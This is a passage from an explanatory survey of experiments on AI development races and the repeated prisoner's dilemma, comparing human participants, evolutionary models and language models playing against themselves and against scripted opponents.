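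Researchers who infer strategies from people's choices face a related problem. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) surveys experiments on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, including several that estimate how many participants follow each strategy on a list. The estimates assume that each participant sticks to one listed strategy but sometimes makes mistakes. If the list omits a popular strategy, most of its followers are counted under the listed strategy most like it. For instance, if the list omitted CAS, some of its users might be classified as tit-for-tat players who made a mistake in the first round.

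### What the participants did

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that connects researchers with paid volunteers, and 340 completed the study. Most of the others ran out of time, and 27 failed a comprehension test that allowed five attempts. Participants received £2 for taking part plus 2 pence for each point, so the 100-point prize was worth another £2. The instructions called the options SAFE and UNSAFE and described the goal as technological supremacy. After each round, both players could see each other's moves, payoffs, accumulated risk and progress.

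The researchers registered their hypotheses in May 2024, before collecting any data. They expected participants to play safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected participants' attitudes to risk to predict their choices. The data supported neither hypothesis.

The next table compares participants' unsafe choices from round two onwards with the evolutionary model's predictions in its reference setting, as Pham and colleagues report them.

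| Maximum risk | Participants | Unsafe choices | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% | 99.2% |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% | 98.0% |
| 90% | 136 | 56.4% | 1.9% |

Before the race, Fernández Domingos and Han measured people's attitudes to risk by asking them to choose one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 points to an even chance of 2 or 70. People were as willing to take risks at 90% as at 60%. Their choice of gamble did not predict unsafe play, and Pham and colleagues found a correlation of only −0.015 when they reanalysed the data.

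Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% version to their original plan after seeing the first data, in which many people opened with an unsafe move and later responded to their rival. They revised their model to reflect this and, based on the revised model, expected differences to be clearer at a lower risk. They ran the extra version from November 2024. Unsafe play was indeed about eight percentage points higher there than in either of the other two versions. Both differences were statistically significant, but only barely after a correction for multiple comparisons.

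The three versions are hard to compare because the researchers ran them in different months and with different mixes of participants. South Africans made up 69% of participants in the 10% version, 23% in the 60% version and 43% in the 90% version. The differences between the versions are no longer significant in regressions that adjust for nationality, sex, age and attitude to risk. The lower risk may have encouraged unsafe play, but the evidence for this is weak.

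Inexperience may also explain part of the weak response to risk, since each participant played only one race. In the prisoner's dilemma experiments that Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled, raising the chance of another round from about 10% to 90% increased predicted cooperation in the opening round by 14 percentage points in people's first game, but by 61 points in their fifteenth. The chance of another round differs from the risk of a setback, but people might learn to take account of either by experiencing its consequences. Whether playing a single race makes the experiment more or less realistic is debatable, since AI developers also have little experience of finished races.

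### What went with unsafe choices

After the registered hypotheses failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns using logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of an unsafe choice when the others stay the same. The analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people in 172 pairs. Because the researchers did not specify these tests in advance, the results are better suited to suggesting hypotheses than to confirming them.

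The table shows their fullest exploratory model alongside the regression they had registered to test attitudes to risk. Positive coefficients mean more unsafe play.

| Factor | Exploratory model | Registered model |
|---|---|---|
| Rival's last move was unsafe | 0.607 (p = 0.002) | 0.282 (p = 0.057) |
| Each step ahead of the rival | −0.296 (p = 0.048) | −0.286 (p = 0.064) |
| Own first move was unsafe | 0.217 (p < 0.1) | not included |
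| Own last move was unsafe | −0.193 (not significant) | −0.620 (p < 0.001) |

The rival's last move has the clearest association in the exploratory model. Its coefficient of 0.607 means that the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high after an unsafe move by the rival, enough to raise a 50% chance to about 65%. Both models include interactions between the factors, so this figure applies when the participant's own last move was safe. The association is stronger when that move was unsafe. People therefore reacted to their rivals in the direction that CS and CAS prescribe, but much less reliably.

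This coefficient is half as large in the registered model, which, unlike the exploratory model, gives each pair its own baseline level of unsafe play. Two risk-prone people will tend to follow each other's unsafe moves with their own, even if neither is reacting to the other, so some of the apparent retaliation may reflect differences between pairs.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development*, implies. The coefficient of −0.296 for being a step ahead applies only when both players were safe in the previous round. In that case, a participant who was a step behind had about a third higher odds of choosing Unsafe than one who was level. With the interaction terms added, the coefficient is −0.08 if only the rival was unsafe in the previous round, 0.17 if only the participant was, and 0.21 if both were. In the last two cases, the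 leading player was slightly more inclined to choose Unsafe. Without the participant's first move in the model, even the result for two safe players is not significant (p = 0.113).

The effect of position is hard to isolate because unsafe moves put a player ahead, so the leaders include many people who were inclined to be unsafe from the start. This biases the results against finding that people take more risks when they are behind, and it may hide a real effect. It would also explain why the coefficient for being ahead becomes more negative once the model controls for the first move, a rough measure of that inclination.

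An unsafe first move was associated with more unsafe play later. The association is significant in the simplest model that includes the first move, with a coefficient of 0.291. The coefficient falls to 0.217 and is no longer significant at the 5% level once the model includes the last moves and the players' positions. An early unsafe move may encourage unsafe play later in the race, or people who prefer the faster option may simply choose it from the start.

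Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that these associations do not establish cause and effect, because each player's moves depend on everything both have done so far. A scripted adversary would remove much of this difficulty. Randomly assigning participants to an AS, AU, CS or CAS rival could have shown how people respond to each kind of conduct, and starting some participants a step behind could have isolated the effect of position.

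### How well four scripts describe people

In its reference setting, the evolutionary model matches the participants' behaviour poorly. It predicts that almost everyone will race when the maximum risk is 60% and almost nobody will at 90%, but people chose Unsafe a little over half the time in both versions.

Fernández Domingos and Han bring the model much closer to the observed behaviour by adding noise. In the reference setting, a developer has an 88% chance of copying another that earns one point more. In the best-fitting version, the chance is only 62% even when the other earns 50 points more, and developers try a script at random 5% of the time. All four scripts then coexist, and the model reproduces the broad pattern of more unsafe play at a 10% risk than at the two higher risks.

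This is weak support for the scripts. If developers used all four equally often, 50% of moves in a nine-round race would be unsafe whatever the risk, because the average share of unsafe moves is zero for AS, a third for CS, two thirds for CAS and 100% for AU. A model with enough noise therefore comes close to the human rates of 56% to 64% almost automatically. But the noise needed to reach those rates removes most of the selection by payoff that was supposed to explain why one script replaces another.

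Individual choices are harder to predict than average rates. Pham and colleagues trained a random forest, a statistical method that combines many decision trees, to predict each participant's next move from both players' last moves, the gap between the players, the maximum risk and the round number. In random pairings of one unsafe and one safe choice, the model rated the unsafe choice as more likely to be unsafe 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

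The rival's last move had the largest share of the predictor's total weight, at 48%, compared with 6% for the participant's own last move. If most people had been following AS or AU, their own last move would have predicted their next one very well. The conditional scripts, CS and CAS, do seem to be based on the right influence, but people followed it loosely. The rival's last move would have determined nearly every choice if most people had been following CS or CAS exactly.

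Pham and colleagues also sorted participants into four groups by their overall rate of unsafe play, their first move, and how they reacted to the rival and to the state of the race. About 50% started aggressively and then tended to reciprocate, which resembles CAS. Another 39% started cautiously. The remaining 11% were split equally between people who reciprocated while trying to catch up and people who tended to repeat their own moves. The groups overlapped considerably, so the percentages are rough. Even so, the large aggressive group supports the decision to add a script that opens with an unsafe move.

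CAS, known as suspicious tit-for-tat in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, is much less common there. Across 17 sets of experimental conditions in Dal Bó and Fréchette's survey, researchers attributed between 0% and 14% of play to it, compared with 5% to 55% for tit-for-tat. The race gives people better reasons to open aggressively, because an early lead can decide who wins the prize and two unsafe players earn more per round than two safe ones. A rule that describes people well in one game may therefore make a poor scripted rival in another.

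People may also need longer than one race to settle on a rule. Montero-Porras, Grujić and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring strategies from observations in long iterated Prisoner's dilemma experiments*, had 92 people play 100 rounds with the same partner. About a third came to cooperate most of the time and about a third to defect most of the time, while the rest had mixed experiences. Some groups behaved much like tit-for-tat players, but not consistently. Two participants tried different moves for 25 rounds, defected for the next 50 and cooperated for the last 25, which no single script in the race model could reproduce.

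Montero-Porras and colleagues conclude that experiments with fewer than 25 rounds mostly capture people learning the game. The races in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment lasted 9.6 rounds on average. Some of the noise in their data may therefore come from participants who were still learning how to play. After several more races, those participants might have played more like one of the four scripts, or followed some other strategy.

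## Language models as rival AI developers

Pham and colleagues had seven language models play the two-company race that Fernández Domingos and Han had run with human volunteers: GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano from OpenAI, Gemini-3-Flash, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite from Google, and Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 from Anthropic. Five of the seven are small or fast versions, so the results may not carry over to the same companies' strongest models.

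A language model is an adaptive opponent, but in this race several models behaved almost like scripts.

Each model played against itself. Before every move, a prompt gave it the round number, the maximum risk, the current state of the race and both companies' previous moves. The model replied with Safe or Unsafe. An ordinary computer program then calculated progress, payoffs and setbacks, so a model's arithmetic errors could affect its choices but not the scoring.

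### Checking that a model can follow the race

A model can return a valid move without understanding the game. Pham and colleagues therefore propose a four-level audit. The first level checks that the game program applies the rules correctly. The second tests whether the model knows the rules and can keep track of a race. The third changes the wording or the labels, but not the game, to see whether the model's choices stay the same. The fourth, which comes only after the other three, compares the model's play with people's.

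The researchers wrote 41 questions for the second level and asked many of them in more than one form, for example with new wording, with the answer options reversed or with a calculator's result supplied. This produced 685 answers.

| Skill | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Looking up the payoff for one round | 100.0% |
| Recalling the rules | 97.4% |
| Scoring a finished race | 53.3% |
| Reconstructing the current state from past moves | 37.0% |
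| Updating the state after a move | 22.2% |
| Calculating an expected payoff | 16.7% |
| All questions | 59.1% |

The model had learned the rules but often could not apply them over several rounds. Supplying the calculator's result raised its overall accuracy from 52.1% to 75.6%, so arithmetic accounts for part of the difficulty. Reversing the options made no difference in any of the seven question pairs that tested this. Rewording changed the answer in 12 of 41 pairs, but it changed whether the answer was correct in only three.

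All these answers came from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba. It is not one of the seven models whose races the study compares. Those seven may well understand the game better, but the study reports no comparable test of them. The results therefore show which moves the seven made, but not whether a model that seemed to react to falling behind recognized that it was behind.

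### Extreme policies

The next table shows how often each model played Unsafe. The first column covers the first five rounds at all risk levels. The rates by risk level cover whole races, except the rates for people, which leave out the first round. Pham and colleagues don't give rates by risk level for the two Claude models.

| Player | First five rounds | 10% maximum risk | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
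| GPT-5-nano | 17% | 12.3% | 15.1% | 14.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | – | – | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | – | – | – |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | 57.7% | 49.6% | 56.7% |
| People | 56% | 64.0% | 55.8% | 56.4% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% | 100.0% | 72.3% | 53.9% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 73–83% | 83.8% | 70.8% | 62.6% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% | 100.0% | 80.1% | 69.9% |

GPT-5-nano played almost like Always Safe (AS) and hardly responded to the level of risk. At a maximum risk of 10%, Gemini-3-Flash and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite played exactly like Always Unsafe (AU). They chose Unsafe less often as the risk rose, but still more than half the time at 90%. Each rate comes from only ten races, or 20 players, so small differences between the models mean little.

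Claude Opus 5 used both unconditional scripts. It played Unsafe in almost every round when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%. Its overall Unsafe rate of 33% implies that it also rarely played Unsafe at 60%, since the three risk levels carried equal weight. These are the best unconditional scripts for two companies that always act alike, because two AU players expect slightly more than two AS players at 10% and far less at 60% or 90%. But an AS player at 60% would lose the prize to any rival that made a single unsafe move, and Opus 5 never met such a rival in self-play.

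People's rates of unsafe play covered nearly the whole range from 0% to 100% at every risk level, while most models' rates stayed within a narrow range. GPT-5.4-nano's overall rate was almost the same as the human one, but it responded differently to the rival and to the state of the race than people did.

Pham and colleagues compared whole sequences of moves by pooling the first five rounds played by 420 model players and 340 people. A clustering algorithm, which groups similar sequences without predefined categories, found eleven common patterns. People used all eleven, but 95% of GPT-5-nano's sequences fell into three mostly safe patterns, and nearly all of the two Claude models' sequences fell into two. GPT-5.4-nano was again the exception, with 52% of its sequences fitting none of the eleven.

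A simple classifier then predicted from five rounds which of the eight groups a player belonged to. Random guessing would have been right 12.5% of the time. The classifier correctly identified Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite 96.7% of the time but people only 33.2% of the time, because different people resembled different models.

The comparison is somewhat unequal because the human sample came from hundreds of people who played one race each, while each model's sample came from repeated runs of one system with one prompt. One person who played 30 races might look nearly as uniform as a model. The result still matters to anyone who wants to use a model in place of a population of developers, because running the same model many times does not produce the variety found among people.

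### Responding to the rival and to the state of the race

Pham and colleagues trained a random forest for each model, as they had for people, to predict its next move from the state of the race. The table shows how much of each forest's total weight fell on three of the five factors. Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of safe and unsafe moves that the forest predicted correctly, so 0.50 is no better than guessing.

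| Player | Rival's last move | Gap between the players | Maximum risk | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48% | 14% | 12% | 0.54 |
| GPT-5-nano | 4% | 44% | 16% | 0.50 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 7% | 33% | 22% | 0.53 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 15% | 23% | 35% | 0.81 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 7% | 13% | 40% | 0.81 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 34% | 27% | 17% | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 43% | 0% | 30% | 1.00 |
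| Claude Sonnet 5 | 51% | 4% | 14% | 0.92 |

The most extreme models are the hardest to interpret. GPT-5-nano seems to respond mainly to being ahead or behind, but it played Unsafe so rarely that its forest predicted its moves no better than guessing. The forest for Opus 5 predicted every move correctly and put 43% of its weight on the rival's last move. Pham and colleagues attribute this to the risk level rather than to tit-for-tat. Both companies raced at low risk and took care at high risk, so the rival's last move showed which risk level applied.

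The researchers accept only Sonnet 5's result as resembling the human one, with the rival's last move having the most influence. But Sonnet 5 also played only against itself, so self-play could account for some of the 51% attributed to that move. Playing it against a scripted adversary would separate the effect of self-play from Sonnet 5's response to its rival.

The maximum risk carried the most weight for Gemini-3-Flash and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, which is consistent with their unsafe play falling as the risk rose. Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite relied more on the rival's last move and the gap. The weights do not show the direction of an effect, so they do not distinguish retaliation from its opposite.

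### Personas as loose scripts

A designer can push a model towards a script by describing a character for it to play. Pham and colleagues wrote six personas for a company's executive, ranging from very risk-averse to very willing to take risks, and included one in every prompt of a race. Five of the seven models played with all six. Their unsafe play rose between the most cautious persona and the boldest by 50.5 percentage points for GPT-5-nano, 61.3 for Sonnet 5, 62.8 for Gemini-3-Flash, 81.6 for Opus 5 and 98.2 for GPT-5.4-nano.

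The researchers adapted the six levels from the gambles in the human experiment, where average unsafe play stayed between 49% and 62% whichever gamble people chose. However, the gamble measured an attitude people already had, whereas the persona was an instruction to the model about how to behave.

The two extreme personas made GPT-5.4-nano behave almost like AS and AU. They had a much weaker effect on GPT-5-nano, so a researcher who uses a persona to simulate a "reckless developer" has to check how reckless it makes the chosen model.

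An earlier study, *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025), also used personas for AI developers. It had two older models, GPT-4o and Mistral Large, play a developer, a regulator and a user. In some runs, the prompt told the developer either to work quickly and accept some risks or to be cautious. Even without personas, GPT-4o was generally more trusting and cooperative than Mistral Large under the same payoffs.

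### Races with three to five companies

With more than two companies, each company's income depends on how many others play safe. If *k* of *N* companies are safe in a round, a safe company earns 4/(*k* + 1.5(*N* − *k*)) points, minus 1 point for precautions. An unsafe company earns 1.5 times that fraction, with no deduction. The companies with the most progress at the end share the 100-point prize.

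The following table shows what this implies if all companies behave alike. The last column gives the maximum risk above which they earn more if all play safe than if all play unsafe.

| Companies | All safe, points per round | All unsafe, points per round | Caution pays the group above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 13% |
| 3 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 20% |
| 4 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 26% |
| 5 | −0.20 | 0.80 | 33% |

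Precautions cost each company the same however many rivals it has, but its share of the market shrinks as rivals are added. With five careful companies, each loses money in every round and depends on its share of the prize. Breaking a tie also becomes more attractive with more rivals. An extra half-step raises a company's share of the prize from half to all of it when there are two companies, and from a fifth to all of it when there are five.

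Pham and colleagues ran these larger races with only two models, GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano, for a total of 180 races and 6,120 decisions. Again, all companies in a race used the same model.

| Model | 3 companies | 4 companies | 5 companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 16.2% unsafe | 26.8% | 21.9% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 83.7% unsafe | 87.0% | 84.0% |

Neither model's rate of playing Unsafe rose or fell steadily as the number of companies increased. GPT-5.4-nano played Unsafe far more often in these races than in its two-company races, where its rate was between 50% and 58%. The additional competition may not be the cause, because the study had no two-company races that matched these in every other respect. The payoffs and the length of the prompt also changed with the number of companies, and each combination of model, risk and group size had only ten races.

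The larger races also provide evidence on how the two models responded to their position. In the next table, "leader" includes any company tied for first place, "last" means alone in last place, and "middle" covers the rest.

| Persona | GPT-5-nano: leader / middle / last | GPT-5.4-nano: leader / middle / last |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% / 30.4% / 33.1% | 83.6% / 84.8% / 86.5% |
| Cautious | 5.9% / 14.6% / 12.1% | 3.3% / 1.5% / 0.0% |
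| Intermediate | 40.7% / 38.1% / 32.8% | 95.7% / 88.6% / 91.4% |
| Bold | 63.2% / 54.3% / 50.2% | 99.3% / 100.0% / 100.0% |

GPT-5.4-nano's choices depended mostly on its persona and little on its position in the race. (It made fewer than 20 decisions in each of three conditions: last place with the cautious persona, and middle and last place with the bold one.) With no persona or a cautious one, GPT-5-nano took more risks when it was behind, as would be expected if falling behind drives unsafe development. With the other personas, it took more risks when it was ahead.

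Pham and colleagues attribute the reversal to selection, because companies that often play Unsafe tend to end up in front. Selection also complicated the human results, and it might explain the first pattern too. In a race where everyone has played Safe, all the companies are tied and count as leaders, so the group of leaders fills with players who were cautious anyway.

### Behaviour that has to be measured

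A scripted adversary follows its rule whatever the game is called and however the instructions describe it, but a prompted model may behave differently when the wording changes. Researchers therefore have to run the model to find out how it behaves, and the result may hold only for the prompt they used.

The third level of the audit shows how much wording can matter, although this evidence also comes from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In one test, Pham and colleagues added a small table to the prompt showing how each combination of moves would affect the company's payoff, progress and risk. The rules already implied everything in the table. Unsafe play rose from 52.0% to 60.8%, although the confidence intervals overlap. Only 3.3% of first moves changed, so most of the difference built up later as early changes altered the rest of the race.

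Another test presented the same race through eight stories and replaced the words Safe and Unsafe with the letters P and Q. In the technology story, the model never played Unsafe at any risk level, but in others it did so up to about a third of the time. The story affected the model's play only when P stood for Safe, not when Q did.

These results are better evidence of instability than of any particular effect. The letter assignments were not fully independent of other features of the runs, and the model failed the comprehension test for this version, getting only 12.5% of its state updates right. A model that passed the test might produce more consistent results.

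Other researchers have found similar instability in a different game. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reports on a bluffing game that GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku played under three descriptions of the same incentives. The wording greatly changed how often they bluffed, and its effects differed between the models. Each model played only ten games per description, so the results can at most indicate the direction of these effects. The revised paper corrects an error in the original analysis that had made it look as if two of the descriptions eliminated bluffing.

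The layout of a persona may also affect how a language model plays. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) sets out a way to test this by giving models the same character as a paragraph, a list and a table while the payoffs stay fixed. Such checks help establish how a language model behaves when it stands in for a rival developer. They would be pointless for AS or tit-for-tat, whose rules are fixed.

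### A simulated race between named companies

*AGI Multi-Agent Alignment Simulation* (DavidGhiberdic and Zoe L, 2026) gives language models much more freedom than the race game, which offers two moves and no conversation. This proof of concept, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in May 2026, simulates competition to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work. Its design is loosely based on *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), a study of language models in simulated nuclear crises.

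Four companies compete: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Each company's own model makes its decisions, so Claude plays Anthropic and Gemini plays Google DeepMind. The United States and China also appear, but no model plays them. Their computing power grows automatically, and scheduled events such as new tariffs or a partial nationalisation of computing power can change their circumstances. A panel of models adjusts the two countries' values at the end of each year.

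Each turn represents a year, in which a company can take up to two of seven actions. It can buy computing power, build infrastructure faster, invest money, build influence, spread a narrative, weaken a competitor's influence or lobby its government. Companies can also exchange short messages. DavidGhiberdic and Zoe L included these because an earlier experiment by other researchers had raised cooperation between language models from 0% to 96.7% by letting them communicate.

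Each company chooses whether to race or hold back, but within limits. It starts with scores from 0 to 100 for its time horizon, transparency, risk tolerance and democratic tendency. A language model generated these scores in response to separate prompts, and the designers partly adjusted them. The scores can change by no more than 5 points a year. Before a company acts, a jury of three models (Claude, GPT and Gemini) checks its reasoning and plan against its description and the rules. If the plan still fails after two revisions, the company loses its turn.

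A second jury of the same three models gives each company an alignment score for its conduct and rates the prosperity of the whole world. A company's overall score combines its alignment score with a measure that weights computing power, capital and influence about equally.

DavidGhiberdic and Zoe L ran the simulation dozens of times, with each run covering three simulated years. A breakthrough in alignment research encouraged companies to be more open, while nationalisation encouraged them to build up resources. Runs in which companies exchanged messages had higher prosperity scores. Claude consistently improved most from its starting position, but no company achieved a dominant win, which the designers had defined as finishing with twice the runner-up's score. DeepSeek's model kept increasing its transparency and democratic tendency, apparently against the values it had been given. The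 designers do not know why, but suggest that their set-up may encourage good behaviour.

The weights in the overall score strongly influenced how the models behaved. The simulated companies bought computing power and invested when resources counted for more, but communicated more honestly and showed more restraint in acquiring computing power when alignment did. Because the models evidently responded to how the designers scored them, it is hard to treat their restraint as a forecast of what real companies would do.

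These runs establish very little about a real AI race. DavidGhiberdic and Zoe L call their findings preliminary and say firm conclusions would need more and longer runs. Three turns are too few to show whether cooperation lasts, and the post gives no statistics to separate a pattern from chance. Claude, GPT and Gemini are also used on the juries that grade their own companies, while DeepSeek's model is not, so the scores are not independent of the players.

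None of the seven actions lets a company test a system more thoroughly or delay its release, so the simulation has no direct equivalent of choosing Safe over Unsafe. A company can show caution only by buying less computing power or by getting a better mark from the jury. Each model carries its developer's name but doesn't face that developer's investors, regulators or staff, so Claude's moves are evidence about Claude under a particular prompt and much weaker evidence about Anthropic.

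## Language models against fixed opponents in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

When two copies of a language model keep racing, each might prefer to race or might be retaliating against the other. Researchers can separate these explanations by playing every model against the same scripted adversary, so that differences in play can be attributed to the models rather than to the opponent's strategy.

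Most studies of this kind use the repeated prisoner's dilemma with Axelrod's payoffs rather than an AI race. In an early example, *Nicer Than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2024), Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 played opponents that moved at random. Where conditions discouraged cooperation, the models trusted the opponent at first but then mostly defected, much as grim trigger would. Playing a random opponent can show whether a model retaliates but not whether it can build cooperation, because nothing the model does affects the opponent's next move. Later studies added opponents scripted to react to the model's moves.

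### Thirteen scripts for 25 models

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers in 38 games. He programmed 13 opponents for the cooperation games. They include players that always cooperate, always defect or move at random, and the strategies tit-for-tat and grim trigger. Generous tit-for-tat forgives 10% of defections, suspicious tit-for-tat opens with a defection, and reverse tit-for-tat does the opposite of the model's last move. Win-stay, lose-shift cooperates if both players made the same move last round and defects otherwise. Gradual punishes with longer and longer runs of defection, and soft majority cooperates if the model has cooperated more than half the time.

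These opponents follow the same rules against every model, so a difference between two models can't come from a rival that adapted to one of them. The same rule does not always produce the same moves, however. Tit-for-tat treats a cooperative model well and a hostile one badly, so two models facing it soon have different histories. Only the unconditional scripts make identical moves against everyone. (Affonso calls all 13 deterministic, but the random player and generous tit-for-tat both involve chance.)

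The table shows results for ten of the models. The last two columns give the share of moves on which each model cooperated after its rival cooperated and after its rival defected.

| Model | Developer | Cooperation overall | After cooperation | After defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 71.5% | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Google | 56.8% | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 53.7% | 72.2% | 1.5% |
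| GPT-4o Mini | OpenAI | 50.3% | 67.2% | 18.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 48.4% | 64.8% | 4.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Anthropic | 39.8% | 68.5% | 5.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Meta | 19.9% | 14.3% | 22.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Google | 8.3% | 12.5% | 6.1% |
| GPT-5 Mini | OpenAI | 6.3% | 10.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-5 Nano | OpenAI | 1.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Cooperation fell with each generation of OpenAI's Mini series, from 50.3% (GPT-4o) to 38.5% (GPT-4.1) and 6.3% (GPT-5), but rose with each generation of Google's Flash series, from 8.3% (Gemini 2.0) to 28.5% (2.5) and 56.8% (3). Anthropic's four larger models cooperated between 69% and 72% of the time, and its two smaller ones about 40%. OpenAI's and Google's larger models showed no simple trend. GPT-5.4 was far more cooperative than GPT-5 Mini, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 35.7%, was less cooperative than Gemini 3 Pro, at 56.2%. A simulation that casts "an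 OpenAI model" as a rival could therefore get very different levels of cooperation depending on the version.

The overall rates pool ten games, only four of which Affonso classes as prisoner's dilemmas. One of those four awards 7 points for exploiting a cooperator, so players who take turns exploiting each other average 3.5 points a round, more than they would earn from steady cooperation. The other six games include one about contributing to a public good and one about whether to visit a bar that may be crowded, where staying away has little to do with restraint towards a rival.

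Sixteen models, most of them small, played the scripts and one another, with five trials per pairing. Nine larger models played only the scripts, with one trial each. Affonso's headline result, a 48-fold gap in cooperation between Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 Nano, compares a model from the second group with one from the first.

Affonso's figures allow a rough check on how much this matters. Opponents had cooperated before 72% of Opus 4.6's moves and 50% of Haiku 4.5's. If Opus had met as much defection as Haiku did and responded at the rates in the table, it would have cooperated about 49% of the time, against 37% for Haiku. The gap would shrink from 32 percentage points to 12. This adjustment overcorrects, since a cooperative model prompts some of its opponents' cooperation, but it makes the difference between Anthropic's larger and smaller models less certain. It doesn't change GPT-5 Nano's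 position, because that model almost never cooperated even after its opponent had.

Affonso describes the Gemini 3 models as grudge-holders that resemble grim trigger, because they hardly ever cooperated after a defection. Tit-for-tat also never cooperates right after a rival defects. The two rules differ only once a rival has defected and then returned to cooperation, and the percentages in the table do not show those cases separately.

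The last round gives clearer evidence. Affonso's prompts stated the number of rounds, usually ten, so the models knew when nobody could punish them any more. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated on 54.1% of moves in round nine and on none in round ten. Claude Opus 4.6 barely changed, from 55.6% to 56.9%. People typically cooperate between 10% and 20% of the time in a known final round. Both models had played only against scripts, and a script like tit-for-tat does not take the end of the game into account, so Gemini's sudden change must have come from the model itself.

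### Seven tournaments with growing and shrinking populations

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, entered language models in seven tournaments against classic strategies. Most tournaments began with ten classic strategies and two language models, with two copies of each, for a total of 24 players. In each of five phases, every player played every other, and strategies with a higher average score per move received more copies in the next phase. After each round, a match had a 10%, 25% or 75% chance of ending, depending on the tournament. The models made 31,949 decisions and wrote a short reason for each.

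The classic players included tit-for-tat and two of its variants, as well as grim trigger, Gradual, a player that alternated between cooperating and defecting, and one that moved at random. The most successful was often a Bayesian program. It estimated whether its opponent was most likely playing tit-for-tat, grim trigger, always cooperate or always defect, and played the best response to that strategy. Like DOWNING in Axelrod's tournament, it was an optimising player rather than a script.

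None of the ten opponents always cooperated or always defected, so the evidence on how models treat friendly and hostile opponents comes from how the models responded to the previous round. The next table covers the two more advanced models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. "Exploited" means that the model cooperated while its opponent defected, and "exploiting" means the reverse.

| Chance of ending | Model | Cooperation overall | After mutual cooperation | After being exploited | After exploiting |
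|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | GPT-4o mini | 87.6% | 99.2% | 15.5% | 33.3% |
| 10% | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.2% | 99.2% | 3.4% | 20.2% |
| 25% | GPT-4o mini | 87.1% | 99.5% | 18.5% | 55.9% |
| 25% | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76.8% | 98.1% | 1.7% | 12.8% |
| 75% | GPT-4o mini | 95.7% | 100% | 16.7% | – |
| 75% | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In the longer games, Gemini and OpenAI's models both kept cooperation going at least 98% of the time once it was under way. They differed after a defection by either side, when Gemini was much less likely to return to cooperation. This contrast is narrower than Payne and Alloui-Cros suggest when they call Gemini ruthless and OpenAI's models trusting.

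In the tournament where each match had a 75% chance of ending after every round, Gemini defected almost every time and grew from 2 copies to 16, while GPT-4o mini kept opening with cooperation and had died out by the third phase. The threat of retaliation can make steady cooperation worthwhile only if the chance of another round is at least 50%, and here it was 25%. GPT-4o mini retaliated on five of the six occasions when a match continued after a rival had exploited it, but most matches ended before it had the chance.

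Gemini's success also depended partly on its opponents. Seven of the ten classic strategies always open with cooperation, so a player that defects in the first round collects 5 points from each of them and usually doesn't meet them again. Against opponents that opened with defection, the same move would have earned 1 point.

In the last tournament, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku joined the other two models, the Bayesian program and the random player. Claude was the most forgiving, cooperating 62.6% of the time after being exploited, compared with 47.3% for GPT-4o mini and 9.1% for Gemini. The final population had six Gemini players, six Bayesian ones, five Claudes and three GPT-4o minis. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, so a difference of one or two copies means little, and all five models they used are small and now old. However, the behaviour of a newer model, Gemini 3 Pro,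 in Affonso's final rounds gives some support to the finding that Gemini's play depends on how much of the game remains.

### A rival that changes its script

To imitate a developer that changes course, a designer can write a script that follows one rule for part of the game and another for the rest. The adversary is still scripted because the designer sets the switch before play begins.

In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025), Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani of Microsoft entered language models in a tournament against 240 classical strategies. Games either lasted 50 rounds or had a 5% chance of ending after each round. They report that the models did at least as well as the best classical strategies. They then changed the opponent's strategy mid-game and compared the best-performing model with ten people in the same situation.

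| Player and rival | Rounds to recover | Cooperation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, rival switches once | 5.4 | 62.3% | 3.76 |
| Model, rival switches once | 3.7 | 66.8% | 4.01 |
| People, rival never switches | 3.2 | 78.5% | 4.12 |
| Model, rival never switches | 2.1 | 81.4% | 4.25 |

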